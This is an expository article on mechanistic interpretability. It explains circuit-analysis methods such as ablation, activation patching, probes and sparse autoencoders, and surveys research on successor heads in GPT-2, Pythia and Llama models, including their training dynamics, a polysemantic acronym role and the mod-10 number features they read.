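# Successor heads and other language model mechanisms that work across many inputs

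## What it means for a mechanism to work across inputs

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and scores every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Training adjusts the network's weights on enormous amounts of text, and nobody writes the procedures that the finished network runs. Mechanistic interpretability tries to recover those procedures from the weights and from the numbers the network computes along the way. Researchers usually study a narrow set of prompts, often one sentence template with the nouns swapped, and then describe what they found as a general algorithm. Sometimes that description is accurate, as it was for successor heads, single components that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "7" into "8". For two-number arithmetic, researchers who looked closer found a collection of narrow rules instead.

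### One token's path through a transformer

The GPT, Gemini and Claude models all use a design called the transformer. The easiest way to understand it is to follow a single token, as Beckmann and Queloz do in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025). For example, a competent model continues the prompt "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". For simplicity, we treat "Colosseum" as one token, though real models may split it.

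The model first replaces each token with a list of numbers called its embedding. The embedding of "in" is the same in every sentence, apart from a code for its position. Each position then has a running vector, called the residual stream. Every later component reads from that vector and adds its output to it.

Attention heads move information between positions. At the final "in", a head computes a query from the current stream and compares it with a key from each position up to and including its own; a good match produces a high attention weight. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) gives the head's output at position $i$ as

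$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}$$

where $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$, $a_{ij}$ is the attention weight on it, and $W_{OV}$ is a fixed matrix. The weights settle where the head looks. The matrix, known as the OV circuit, settles what the head writes given what it looks at. A researcher can therefore study the writing half without any prompt, by feeding in the vector for one token and reading off the result.

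An MLP layer processes each position separately. Researchers count these layers from zero, so the first is MLP0. Each layer expands the position's vector, applies a function that blocks weak signals, and compresses the result. In the Colosseum prompt, MLP layers at the "Colosseum" position probably add something like "in Rome" to that position's stream, and a later attention head copies it to the final "in". After the last layer, a matrix turns the stream at that final position into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula converts the logits into probabilities.

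### Checking a story about the inside of a model

That explanation of the Rome example is a guess until someone tests it by intervening on the network. The crudest intervention is ablation, which replaces a component's output with zero, or with its average over many prompts, to see how the model's output changes. But ablation does damage whether the component matters for handling English, recognizing a landmark or supplying a location, so the damage alone doesn't show which of these the component does.

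Activation patching is more selective. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates it with the prompts "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". A researcher runs the model on the first prompt and saves its internal values, then runs it on the second while overwriting one component's output with the saved one. If the logit for "Paris" rises and the logit for "Rome" falls, the component carries information about which landmark the prompt names. Patching from an Italian version of the sentence would instead show which components carry information about the language.

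Putting a component's value from the wrong prompt into the right one tests whether the component is necessary, and the reverse swap tests whether it is sufficient. The two tests can give different results. For example, if either of two heads can do the job alone, each is sufficient but neither is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda also point out that a patching result applies only to the distribution of prompts tested.

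A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a model's activations to predict some property, such as whether a landmark is in Italy. A linear probe computes $w \cdot x + b$ and predicts "yes" if the result is positive. A successful probe shows that the information is present in readable form, but not that the model uses it, so careful studies add an intervention. Beckmann and Queloz describe Othello-GPT, a small model trained on move lists from the board game Othello. Researchers used probes to read the state of the board from the model's activations. When they altered this internal board, the model produced moves that were legal only on the altered board.

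Unlike probes, sparse autoencoders don't require researchers to name a property in advance. A transformer layer can represent more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions, which makes single neurons hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a second network with a much wider hidden layer, trained to reconstruct the transformer's activations while keeping nearly all of its own hidden units at zero. Ideally, each active unit then stands for one recognisable thing. In an autoencoder trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, one unit responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. Researchers still dispute how often these units match features that the model itself uses.

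Suppose these tools have singled out a few dozen components and connections behind "Rome". Such a subset is a circuit, and the obvious check is to run it with everything else ablated. Faithfulness measures how closely the circuit then reproduces the whole model. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, use the formula

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}$$

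Here $m$ is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the wrong one, $G$ is the full model, $C$ is the circuit alone, and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything ablated, including the circuit, using values from the contrasting prompt. If the right answer is "Rome", the wrong one is "Paris", and $m$ is 4 for the full model, 2 for the circuit, and −4 for the fully ablated model, faithfulness is (2 + 4)/(4 + 4), or 0.75.

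The ratio can exceed 1, but this is not a sign of success. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) got 2.59 from a simpler version of the ratio on an altered prompt, and traced the excess to the ablation procedure. Keeping every outgoing connection of the chosen components, instead of only the selected connections, can also inflate a circuit's apparent accuracy, by up to 85 percentage points in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026).

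### A clean algorithm in a very small network

Probably the tidiest result of these methods comes from *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023), which trained a one-layer transformer only on addition modulo 113. Sums wrap around like hours on a clock, so 55 + 71 gives 126 − 113, or 13. Training used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network first memorised those and failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%.

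Inside, they found trigonometry. The embedding places each number $a$ on a circle at the angle $w_k a$, with $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, and stores the sine and cosine of that angle (a Fourier feature). Call the angle for the first number $\alpha$ and the angle for the second $\beta$. The attention and MLP layers combine the two through the identity

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\,\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\,\sin\beta$$

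and its counterpart for the sine, which amounts to rotating by $a$ and then by $b$. Each candidate answer $c$ then gets a logit built from $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, which peaks at the right sum. The circle closes on itself, so the wrapping takes no extra step.

A single circle would barely separate the correct answer from its neighbours. At $k = 1$, the correct answer 13 scores 1, and the wrong answers 12 and 14 score 0.998. The network that Nanda and colleagues analyzed used five frequencies, $k$ = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Adding those five waves with equal weight gives 13 a score of 5 and its two neighbours about −2. Ablation supports this account. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the network's error substantially, and removing everything except the five cut it by 70%.

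It was unclear whether models trained on ordinary text contain anything comparable. Nanda and colleagues described their measures as specific to small networks and one task. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which built on their work, made the same point about the Fourier transforms. At the end of that year, *Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) still reported that the field had struggled to find recurring, interpretable components outside toy models. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites work in which even toy models learned qualitatively different mechanisms for the same sums when the training settings changed. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) offers a theory of how Fourier features emerge from random starting weights, again in a two-layer network that only does modular addition.

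### Six questions about generality

The modular-addition network generalised in a limited sense. It trained on 30% of the pairs, so it had seen every number from 0 to 112 many times, and only the pairings were new. The prompt always had the form "a b =", which ruled out most other kinds of new input.

A mechanism is input-general if it does the same job, in the same way, on inputs beyond those on which researchers found it. The term means little until one says which inputs. Suppose somebody has found, on prompts like "12 + 30 =", a component that seems to add. The claim that it generalises could concern any of the following:

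1. New tokens of the same kind: does it also handle "48 + 26 ="?
2. New domains: does it help with "three months after April"?
3. New prompt formats: does it work on "twelve plus thirty equals"?
4. Ordinary text: does it do anything when a sum comes up in a news story that no researcher wrote?
5. Longer inputs: does it cope with five numbers, or with a sum at the end of a long page?
6. Other models: does a component like it exist in a network of another size or from another developer?

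The answers to these questions can easily differ. Suppose all the discovery prompts contained even numbers written in digits. One candidate component adds correctly only when both numbers are even, but it responds to their values however they are written. Another adds any two numbers, but only if they are in digits. Both would give correct sums on the discovery prompts and on new pairs of even numbers in digits, so those prompts couldn't distinguish them. Only the second component would add "13 + 30" correctly, and only the first would add "twelve plus thirty" correctly. Which one is "more general" therefore depends on which question from the list is being asked.

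Circuits in trained models also generalize unevenly. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) describes a circuit that matches verbs to singular or plural subjects. The circuit carries over to new nouns and verbs, new sentence types and Wikipedia text, but it fails on templates with an added adverb.

Changing an arithmetic problem from digits to words matters little to people, but it can greatly reduce a language model's accuracy. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models the same sums and differences in digits and in words. Median accuracy was 87.4% in digits, 36.4% in English words, 17.9% in Spanish and 6.8% in Italian. They then located the 1% of MLP units that contributed most to the digit problems and measured how much the models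 used those units on each worded problem. Answers were almost always wrong when a model barely used the units, and more often right, though still far from reliably, when it used them heavily. This shows that the formats share parts of the model, but de Varda and colleagues concede that they cannot infer from it what computation those parts perform.

The harder part of the definition is that a mechanism must work "in the same way" across inputs, and high faithfulness does not establish this. Rai and colleagues ran a standard circuit search on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using an even mix of addition problems and an unrelated task, recalling which object is in which box. The search returned a single circuit, with a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task. A circuit found on addition alone scored −0.17 on the box task. The mixed circuit therefore combined two separate mechanisms,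 which could not be seen from its faithfulness scores.

It can also be a mistake to conclude that two circuits compute different things because their connections differ. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for one copying task from five models in Pythia, an open family often used in this research, using common tokens for some circuits and rare tokens for others. The circuits differed in their connections, but the connections that differed also helped on the other tokens. A core common to most token groups recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in every model but the smallest. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that different sentence templates trigger different circuits in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, but this difference in wiring alone does not establish a difference in computation.

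A better test than either measure is to find the circuit on one kind of input and run it on another. Rai and colleagues did this for 136 pairs of variants of the same task, which differed in syntax, complexity or subject matter. In 43 pairs each circuit worked on the other's inputs, in 86 only one did, and in 7 neither did. The box task supplied 101 of the pairs, so the proportions are weak evidence about tasks in general. The even-number example would produce one-way transfer, because a circuit for all sums would work on the even ones, but a circuit for only the even ones would fail on the rest. Two distinct mechanisms with some parts in common could also produce it.

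A circuit's faithfulness depended heavily on the item's position in the prompt. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for recalling the first item in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that item and 0.27 on the eighth. This gives some reason to expect circuits to work less well on longer inputs, though it doesn't quite test that.

Whether a mechanism also appears in other models is a separate question from whether it works across inputs. It needs its own definition of sameness, because heads within a layer are numbered arbitrarily. *What, Where, and How* (2026) criticizes the literature for mostly treating such universality as a yes-or-no question. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) distinguishes five ways components of two models might correspond. They might perform the same function (which Trott treats as the minimum), sit at a similar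 depth, appear at a similar point in training, interact with other components in similar ways, or occupy a similar region of weight space.

Trott then tracked heads that attend to the previous token in small Pythia models trained from different random starting points. These heads began to attend strongly to the previous token around training step 1,000 in all four model sizes. Their position in the model varied considerably more than this timing did.

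## Successor heads: one attention head that maps an item to the next

In 2023, Gould, Ho and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small continues "If today is Monday, tomorrow is" with "Tuesday", in *Mechanistically interpreting time in GPT-2 small*. They found that two of the model's 144 attention heads were mostly responsible. One head copies "Monday", and the other maps a day to the next day. With some help from the researchers, the second head also mapped months and numbers to the next in sequence.

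### Seven weekday prompts

The team tested GPT-2 small on one sentence template with seven days, and it got all seven right. They then ablated the heads one at a time by setting each head's output to zero, to its average over sentences like "If today is house, tomorrow is", or to its average over near-nonsense like "If dog is tree, her is". With either average, ablating L10H3 (head 3 in layer 10, both counted from zero) did the most damage. With zeroing, a couple of other heads looked just as important.

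To find out what L10H3 does, the team used the logit lens, which converts each head's output directly into logits and skips the later layers. This method can mislead, especially in early layers, but here the result was fairly clear. On six of the seven prompts, L10H3's top token was the day already in the prompt, which is the wrong answer. The team argues that copying the day keeps the model's predictions on days and pushes unrelated words down the ranking.

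L9H1 was the only head that ranked the correct day above the other six on every prompt. It would still have been a poor predictor on its own, because its top ten tokens also included words with no obvious connection to the task. L10H3 complements it by separating days from all other tokens, while L9H1 separates Tuesday from the other days. The layer 9 MLP seems to correct for the copying, since it lowers the logit of the day in the prompt.

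The team then tried the task with almost all other components removed. They fed both heads the output of layer 0, with that layer's attention heads switched off, forced both to attend only to the day, and passed the result through the layer 9 MLP. This circuit got all seven days right.

Forcing all of L9H1's attention onto the day was a substantial change, because the head normally gave the day an average weight of only 0.21 and most of the rest to the marker at the start of the text. The change improved the full model's predictions. Part of what normally directs the head to the day is the model's developing prediction of "tomorrow", which was usually the leading candidate for the next word by the end of layer 8. Adding five times the output vector for "tomorrow" at that point raised L9H1's attention to the day from 0.21 to 0.59, and subtracting the same amount cut it to 0.03. So the wording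 of the prompt affects how strongly the head attends to the day, and the day it attends to determines which day it promotes.

The team built the circuit for weekdays alone, then tested it on months and numbers. L9H1 ranked the correct month above all others for eleven of the twelve months, and no other head did as well. The stripped-down circuit, again with forced attention, missed only July, for which it gave "Aug" instead of "August". On numbers, the full model did badly with that prompt even up to 10, and worse beyond that. But with its attention forced onto the number, L9H1 produced the right successor for 83 of the numbers from 1 to 100, without L10H3 or the layer 9 MLP.

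When a head attends to a single token, its output is that token's vector multiplied by the head's OV matrix. L9H1 therefore performs the whole step from Monday to Tuesday, or from 7 to 8, by applying one fixed matrix to the vector produced by the earlier layers. The team ended by asking how that matrix works and how much further its ability extends.

### Reading the successor table from the weights

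Rhys Gould and Arthur Conmy, who had supervised the weekday project, took up the second question in *Successor Heads* with two new coauthors. Gould and colleagues dropped the prompt altogether. They traced the shortest route by which a token could influence the output through one head: from the embedding through MLP0 to the head's OV circuit, and from there to the unembedding, the final matrix that turns a vector into logits. With vectors written as rows, as in the formula for a head's output above, and with normalisation steps left out, this gives

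$$M = \mathrm{MLP}_0(W_E)\, W_{OV}\, W_U$$

$W_E$ holds one embedding per row, MLP0 acts on each row separately, and $W_U$ is the unembedding. The result, called the effective OV circuit, is a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The entry in row $s$ and column $t$ is the amount the head would add to the logit of $t$ if it attended only to $s$. GPT-2 small has 50,257 tokens, so each head's table has about 2.5 billion entries, but a study of succession can ignore almost all of them.

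For an input such as "Monday", MLP0 turns the token's embedding into a second vector, which is much closer to what later heads receive. The successor head's OV matrix then transforms this vector, and the unembedding converts the result into a score for every token. The weekday study had already suggested that the MLP0 step matters, since zeroing MLP0 hurt GPT-2 small's answers far more than zeroing any other MLP layer. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Ameisen and Batson (2024) also saw a sharp change in the representation between the embedding and the output of the first MLP layer, in a different model.

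The test for whether the head has incremented "Monday" compares only the scores of the seven days of the week. Suppose (the figures are invented) that "Tuesday" scores 3.1, "Wednesday" 1.4, "Monday" −0.8, and the other four days below 1. "Tuesday" has the highest score of the seven, so the head passes the test for this token. It would still pass if "Tue" or "two" scored 3.5, because those tokens belong to other sequences. A copying head would give "Monday" the highest score and fail.

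Gould and colleagues applied this test to eight families of tokens:

- numerals ("1", "2")
- number words ("one", "two")
- ordinal words ("first", "second")
- days of the week
- abbreviated days ("Mon", "Tue")
- months
- abbreviated months ("Jan", "Feb")
- letters of the alphabet

A head's successor score is the share of test tokens on which it passes. If $T$ is the set of test tokens and $n(t)$ is the item that follows $t$, then

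$$\text{score} = \frac{\left|\{\,t \in T : M_{t,\,n(t)} > M_{t,\,u} \text{ for every other } u \text{ in the family of } t\,\}\right|}{|T|}$$

A successor head is a head that scores above one half.

A head is unlikely to score above one half by chance. A head with random outputs would be right for about one weekday in seven, one month in twelve and one letter in 26. A head that always promoted the same day would be right for only one weekday, and a head that just copied its input would never be right. Searching every head in a model makes a high score by chance more likely, but with this many tokens it would still take extraordinary luck.

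The cutoff is a convention, and the score hides some variation. Because it counts tokens, larger families weigh more. A head could fail on all seven full weekday names, the items that started this line of research, and still qualify easily on numerals and letters. Claiming that a particular head increments days therefore requires checking the days separately.

The effective OV circuit depends on one token at a time, so a single calculation covers every listed token, without a prompt template that might favour some of them. An experiment with prompts tests only a sample of sentences, and the result might not hold for others. The calculation also addresses several of the questions about generality together: other numbers are new tokens of the same kind, months are a new domain, and "seven" in place of "7" is a new format, at least for single tokens. Because the test doesn't depend on a head's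 position in the network, researchers can run it unchanged on every head of another model.

### Which models have a successor head

Gould and colleagues found successor heads in models with between 31 million and 12 billion parameters (the adjustable weights). These included GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models, which came from different developers. This is good evidence for generality across models, at least in Trott's minimal sense of a shared function. Gould and colleagues also found a partly shared representation behind that function, a set of "mod-10" features that track the last digit of an item's place in its sequence. Ameisen and Batson later ran a stricter test, in which items from all the sequences competed with one another. The best head in their 18-layer model still passed this test for about 80% of tokens.

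GPT-2 Large is an exception, since none of its heads passes the threshold, so not every competent language model develops one dominant successor head. Size can't be the reason, because both much smaller and much larger models have successor heads. GPT-2 Large may still be able to continue a sequence by other means. Several weaker heads might each contribute, MLP layers might do it, or the model might compute successors from a representation that the path through MLP0 alone doesn't produce.

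Roman numerals were not among the eight families, so they tested whether the finding extended beyond the families used to define it. The numeral "I" is ambiguous because it is also a letter, whose successor is "J", and an English pronoun, which has no successor. The test avoids some of this ambiguity by comparing "II" only with other Roman numerals, but the head still has to work from a single vector for "I", with no surrounding text to show which meaning applies.

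All the Pythia models that Gould and colleagues tested did well on these numerals, but Meta's original Llama-7B did not. The Pythia result shows that the eight families were not a lucky selection for those models. It doesn't show that a head can increment items from a sequence the model has never seen, because although the numerals were new to the test, the models had presumably met plenty of them in training, in chapter headings and the names of kings. The Llama result shows that good performance on eight families doesn't guarantee good performance on a ninth.

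### When the heads form, and how they change places

The Pythia models are useful for studying how a model changes during training, because their developers saved 154 snapshots of each one over a run of 300 billion tokens. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) used these snapshots to find out when several types of attention head appear in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

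Tigges and colleagues looked for successor heads inside the circuit for one task, "greater-than". A typical prompt is "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", and any number above 32 is an acceptable continuation. A head that attends to "32" and promotes "33" helps, though the task doesn't require the exact successor. At each snapshot, they extracted the circuit, scored every head in it for successor behaviour, and added up the scores.

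Successor behaviour emerged at about the same point in Pythia models of different sizes, soon after two billion training tokens, around when induction heads formed. Each training step covers 2.1 million tokens, so this is roughly step 1,000, about when Trott's previous-token heads appeared. Tigges and colleagues suggest that models learn skills in order of how often the training text requires them. This would explain the common timing, since all the Pythia models were trained on the same text. But because the text was the same, their experiment can't separate the effect of the data from that of the architecture. A model trained on a different mixture of text might form its successor heads earlier or later.

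After that, the total amount of successor behaviour in the circuits declined, but performance on the task did not. Tigges and colleagues raise the possibility that fewer heads do the job but each has a larger effect.

In Pythia-160m, L5H9 was the main successor head for most of training. Towards the end, it lost the behaviour as L11H0, six layers further on, gained it. Nobody has established what links the two changes. They may be an instance of self-repair, in which other parts of a network compensate for a component that stops contributing.

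L5H9 was the successor head in many snapshots of Pythia-160m, but not in the finished model. The more general claim that Pythia-160m has a head that increments items held up much better across snapshots. A researcher who wants to monitor or edit such a head should therefore run the test again after further training, even on the same model.

### What the table of weights leaves out

The effective OV circuit doesn't show whether a head attends to a given token in practice. In GPT-2 small, for example, L9H1 could map most numbers up to 100 to their successors, but the model mostly failed to use this mapping until researchers redirected the head's attention.

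The score also doesn't measure the size of the head's output. It depends only on which item ranks highest within a family, so a head that favours "Tuesday" by a tiny margin counts as much as one that favours it strongly. Ameisen and Batson add that a head can also affect the answer indirectly, by changing what later components do, and that this effect might be larger than the direct one and unrelated to succession.

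The test also uses only the output of MLP0, but real residual streams contain more. By layer 12, a dozen layers have added information to the vector at the position of "Monday", including information about the words before it. The test assumes that the part of the vector that matters for incrementing survives these additions. It also needs every item to be a single token, so it can't be applied directly to a number that the model splits into several tokens.

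Choosing heads by where they attend does not solve the problem either. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) found that the attention pattern that marked the important heads for such sequences differed across three models. A head's real role has to be observable when the model processes text that nobody wrote to test it.

### One successor head on ordinary text

For that test, Gould and colleagues chose L12H0, the successor head of Pythia-1.4B. They took 128 passages from the Pile, a large public collection of web pages, books, code and papers used to train the Pythia models. At each point in a passage, they could compare the intact model's next-token prediction with its prediction with the head ablated.

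Gould and colleagues measured the head's effect on the model's loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the token that actually comes next. If ablating the head lowers that probability from 0.5 to 0.25, the loss rises by about 0.69, and that increase is counted as the head's contribution. They then grouped the cases where the head reduced the loss according to what it appeared to be doing. In succession cases, the next token follows an earlier item in a sequence, as "4." follows "3." in a numbered list. In greater-than cases, the next number is larger than an earlier one but not necessarily its immediate successor, as in a range of years. In copying cases, the next token repeats an earlier one. In acronym cases, the next token abbreviates earlier words, as "WHO" does for "World Health Organization".

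They reported both how much L12H0 reduced the loss and the number of "winning" cases, in which it helped more than any other attention head.

| Behaviour | Share of reduced loss | Share of winning cases |
|---|---|---|
| Succession | 38.2% | 43.4% |
| Acronyms | 10.8% | 23.8% |
| Greater-than | 10.5% | 18.9% |
| Copying | 11.7% | not listed separately |
| Other | 28.7% | 14% |

Succession is the largest category on both measures. The 38.2% figure is more impressive than it may sound, because most words in ordinary text don't continue any sequence, so a large part of the head's contribution comes from a small part of the text. The result is also what we would expect if the table of weights describes something the model uses. Gould and colleagues chose L12H0 for its successor score, which involves no text, and succession still ranked first in passages they drew at random.

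The greater-than cases probably belong with succession. In the head that Ameisen and Batson examined, later numbers in the sequence also scored well, while the scores of earlier ones almost always fell. The same table of weights would then promote "33" most strongly after "32", and also give some support to "34" and "35". If so, the two categories together account for nearly half of the reduction in loss. Copying is harder to explain this way, since a head with a high successor score should usually score the next item above the current one. The head may copy tokens that belong to no sequence, which the successor score doesn't cover.

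All these percentages depend on the ablation method. Setting the head's output to zero removes both its usual background contribution and anything specific to the passage, whereas replacing it with an average leaves the background in place. The result also depends on whether later layers can respond to the change. Gould and colleagues compared ablation methods and found that the shares changed with the method. The earlier weekday study had the same problem in GPT-2 small, where L10H3 stood out under averaging but other heads had comparable effects under zeroing. The ranking of behaviours is therefore more informative than the exact percentages, and a figure such as 38.2% should always be reported with its ablation method.

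Numbered lists were a cleaner test of succession than the Pile passages because every prompt called for it. L12H0 helped the model predict the next number in all 64 prompts. These prompts can't show how often the head does something else, but they show that it attends to the right place and affects the model's predictions in one common setting, which the weights alone could not establish.

The acronyms are the most surprising entry in the table, because knowing the order of a sequence doesn't help anyone get from "World Health Organization" to "WHO". Acronyms made up almost a quarter of the cases in which L12H0 was the most helpful head in the model, so this is very unlikely to be a side effect. Gould and colleagues describe the head as polysemantic, meaning that it does several unrelated things. Researchers had mostly used the term for single neurons, but L12H0 is an attention head with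 two functions that people can easily recognise.

The successor score could not have revealed the second job because it uses only the table's rows for items in the eight families, which don't include "World" or "Health". Any function that a head performs on other tokens goes unnoticed until someone examines text where it occurs.

The name "successor head" therefore describes only part of what a head may do. L12H0 increments items in the same way whether or not it also helps with acronyms, so its role in acronyms doesn't undermine the claim that its succession mechanism is input-general. But a large contribution from L12H0 at some point in a news article doesn't necessarily mean that the model is counting. And if someone ablates the head to measure how much a model relies on succession, part of the damage will come from acronyms that the model no longer completes.

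## The number features behind successor heads, and where they fail

The fixed matrix in a successor head could store a separate association for every token, or it could use components that tokens from different sequences share. For example, "March", "third" and "3" all come third in their sequences. If their vectors share a component for third place, the same piece of the matrix can map third place to fourth for all of them. In 2023, Gould and colleagues found such a component shared by numbers and months, and they could use it to change the head's output. The same edits failed on days and letters.

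### Splitting a token into position and sequence

Suppose the vector that MLP0 produces for "March" is roughly the sum of two parts, one for "third in its sequence" and one for "month". Then it should be possible to build the vector for "May" without using "May" at all, by taking the position from "fifth" and the sequence from "March". Gould and colleagues trained two matrices to do this. With $x_t$ for the MLP0 vector of token $t$, written as a row, the aim is

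$$x_{\text{fifth}}\,P + x_{\text{March}}\,S \approx x_{\text{May}}$$

The matrix $P$ projects a vector onto its position part, and $S$ projects it onto its sequence part. Gould and colleagues trained both on pairs of tokens, so that the sum of one token's position part and the other's sequence part decoded to the token with that position in that sequence. The matrices can't memorise the answers for all the pairs, because $P$ gives the same output for "fifth" whichever token it is paired with. If tokens like "fifth" and "March" had no separable parts, no choice of $P$ and $S$ would work across many pairs.

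They then tested the matrices on pairs held out from training, and on Roman numerals. In each case they tried decoding the recombined vector back into a token, and also passed it through the successor head to see whether the head produced the next item.

| What happens to the recombined vector | Held-out pairs | Roman numerals |
|---|---|---|
| Decoded back into a token | 1.00 | nearly perfect |
| Passed through the successor head | 0.90 | 0.125 |

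The decoding results are close to the best possible. The 0.90 result is also impressive, and it matters more because it shows that a component of the model can use the artificial vector in place of a real one. But for Roman numerals, the head gives the right successor only one time in eight.

That failure is odd, because the successor heads of the Pythia models increment ordinary Roman numerals well. A head that can turn the real vector for "IV" into "V" mostly fails on a reconstructed vector, even though the reconstruction decodes to "IV". So the reconstruction must lack something that the head uses but decoding doesn't require. This is probably because a vector only has to be closer to "IV" than to other tokens to decode correctly, so it can still have large errors in directions that the head uses. The split into position and sequence is real, but the two matrices don't capture everything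 the head needs, and the missing part matters more for a new sequence than for new pairs.

Ameisen and Batson found signs of the same split in the heads themselves. The best successor head in their model mapped "1" most strongly to "2", but it also promoted "two", "second" and "February". The second-best head ranked the right successor first for about 60% of tokens, and its mistakes were usually tokens from a related sequence, such as a number word instead of a numeral. They then used independent component analysis on all the model's heads to look for a small set of patterns that could be added together in different amounts to reproduce each head's table of scores. One pattern advanced a token by one place but only loosely specified its sequence. Others did roughly the reverse. For example, one promoted a nearly even mix of small numbers and ordinals for any English number. Ameisen and Batson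 presented this work as preliminary, and the patterns weren't entirely clean, but they noted that the results fit a separate code for position and for sequence.

In GPT-2 small, L9H1 seems to preserve the position part better than the sequence part. *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023) reports that L9H1 doesn't appear to output months when given a month, but that it is the only head in the model that outputs the next rank, which for "February" would be "third". This is compatible with the weekday study, in which L9H1 picked the right month for eleven of the twelve, because that study compared the months only with one another. "March" can score higher than the other eleven months and still score lower than "third". The weaker sequence part would also help explain why GPT-2 small needs a second head that copies the day already in the prompt.

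### Features for the last digit

The model could code a position as a separate direction for every place, as a point on a single line where 80 lies further along than 8, or as something closer to written digits. To find out which, Gould and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the MLP0 vectors of number tokens and identified the most important feature for each token.

Tokens with the same last digit tended to have the same most important feature. On average across the ten classes (numbers ending in 0, numbers ending in 1, and so on), 58.5% of the tokens in a class shared it. It is striking that these mod-10 features emerged, because an autoencoder isn't trained to look for last digits. The feature for 2 is present in "2" and "32", and also in "February", the second month.

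Still, the top feature was something else for the other 41.5% of tokens. The sparse autoencoder may be part of the reason. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) argue that when a model stores something in two or more dimensions, such as an angle on a circle, a sparse autoencoder is likely to cover it with many overlapping units rather than two. If the last digit is stored as an angle, tokens ending in 4 could be divided among several units that point in nearly the same direction, which would make the sharing look weaker than it is. Nobody has shown that this accounts for the 41.5%, though.

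Gould and colleagues also made two checks that don't depend on the autoencoder. First, they trained a linear probe to read the last digit from number tokens, then applied it to 102 other tokens. The probe got 94 right, compared with about ten expected from guessing. So the direction that marks "ends in 3" among numbers also marks third place in most of the other tokens they tried. Second, they looked at individual neurons in MLP0 and found some that fire with period 10 as the numbers go up. Such a neuron might respond to 4, 14 and 24 but not to the numbers in between. The last-digit code is therefore already present in MLP0, the layer that supplies the successor head's input in these tests.

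A few months earlier, Teplica (2023), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Counting in Distil-GPT2*, had found the same period of ten in a smaller, six-layer model. The model's task was to continue runs such as "147 148 149 150". The embeddings of the numbers from 0 to 361 already showed a pattern that repeated every ten, on top of much slower variation. Teplica then ablated MLP neurons one at a time to find those that mattered most for counting, and examined roughly the top 0.5%. The last digit explained most of the behaviour of about a third of these neurons. One neuron in layer 1, for example, fired much more strongly on numbers ending in 1. The activations of another third varied slowly with the size of the number. One of those neurons fired mostly on numbers below 30 and between 90 and 140.

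The slow neurons matter because the last digit alone isn't enough to get from 32 to 33. It only narrows the answer to numbers ending in 3, so some other part of the representation has to rule out 13 and 73.

Number words share at least some of this code. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024) describes probes that read a number digit by digit from a model's activations. Without any training on words, the probes reached a peak accuracy of 68.6% on the words "zero" to "fifty" in Llama 3 8B, in layer 14. That is much better than chance, though the probes were much more accurate on numerals, reaching 100% in one layer of Mistral 7B.

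Gould and colleagues reproduced the mod-10 features in Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-2.8B and a GPT-2 Medium. Because these models cover only two families and a modest range of sizes, the evidence for the features is weaker than the evidence for successor heads themselves. Later work makes it more plausible that the features are widespread. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, compared number embeddings in eight models from the OLMo, Llama and Phi families. They broke the embeddings down into waves of different periods and found that the 63 strongest frequencies were the same in all eight models. Other tokens that the models had in common showed no such agreement. This shows that many models store numbers periodically, but not that their successor heads read the periodic part.

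### Swapping one digit for another

To find out whether the head reads the mod-10 features, Gould and colleagues edited them. Take the MLP0 vector for "fifth", subtract the feature for 5, and add the feature for 7:

$$x' = x_{\text{fifth}} - f_5 + f_7$$

If $f_5$ and $f_7$ carry the position, $x'$ should behave like "seventh", and the head's output for $x'$ is "eighth". The edit uses nothing specific to ordinals, since the features come from an autoencoder trained on numbers. The subtraction left intact the part of "fifth" that makes it an ordinal, and the head incremented the new position. This is much stronger evidence than a probe could provide, because the edit changes the head's answer in the direction and by the amount predicted.

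When the target digit was larger than the original, the edit succeeded in 89% of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and in 53% for months. A random choice of month would be right about one time in twelve, so the effect on months is clearly real, but the features evidently control months less well than numbers.

A code based on the last digit is ambiguous for months. January is the first month and November the eleventh, so both should carry the feature for 1, and February and December should both carry the feature for 2. If someone edits a month to have the feature for 2, the head could reasonably output "March" or "January". The numbers 20 to 29 don't have this problem, because each last digit occurs once. These clashes may account for most of the gap between 53% and 89%, but that is a guess. Another possible explanation is that the month tokens carry weaker versions of the features.

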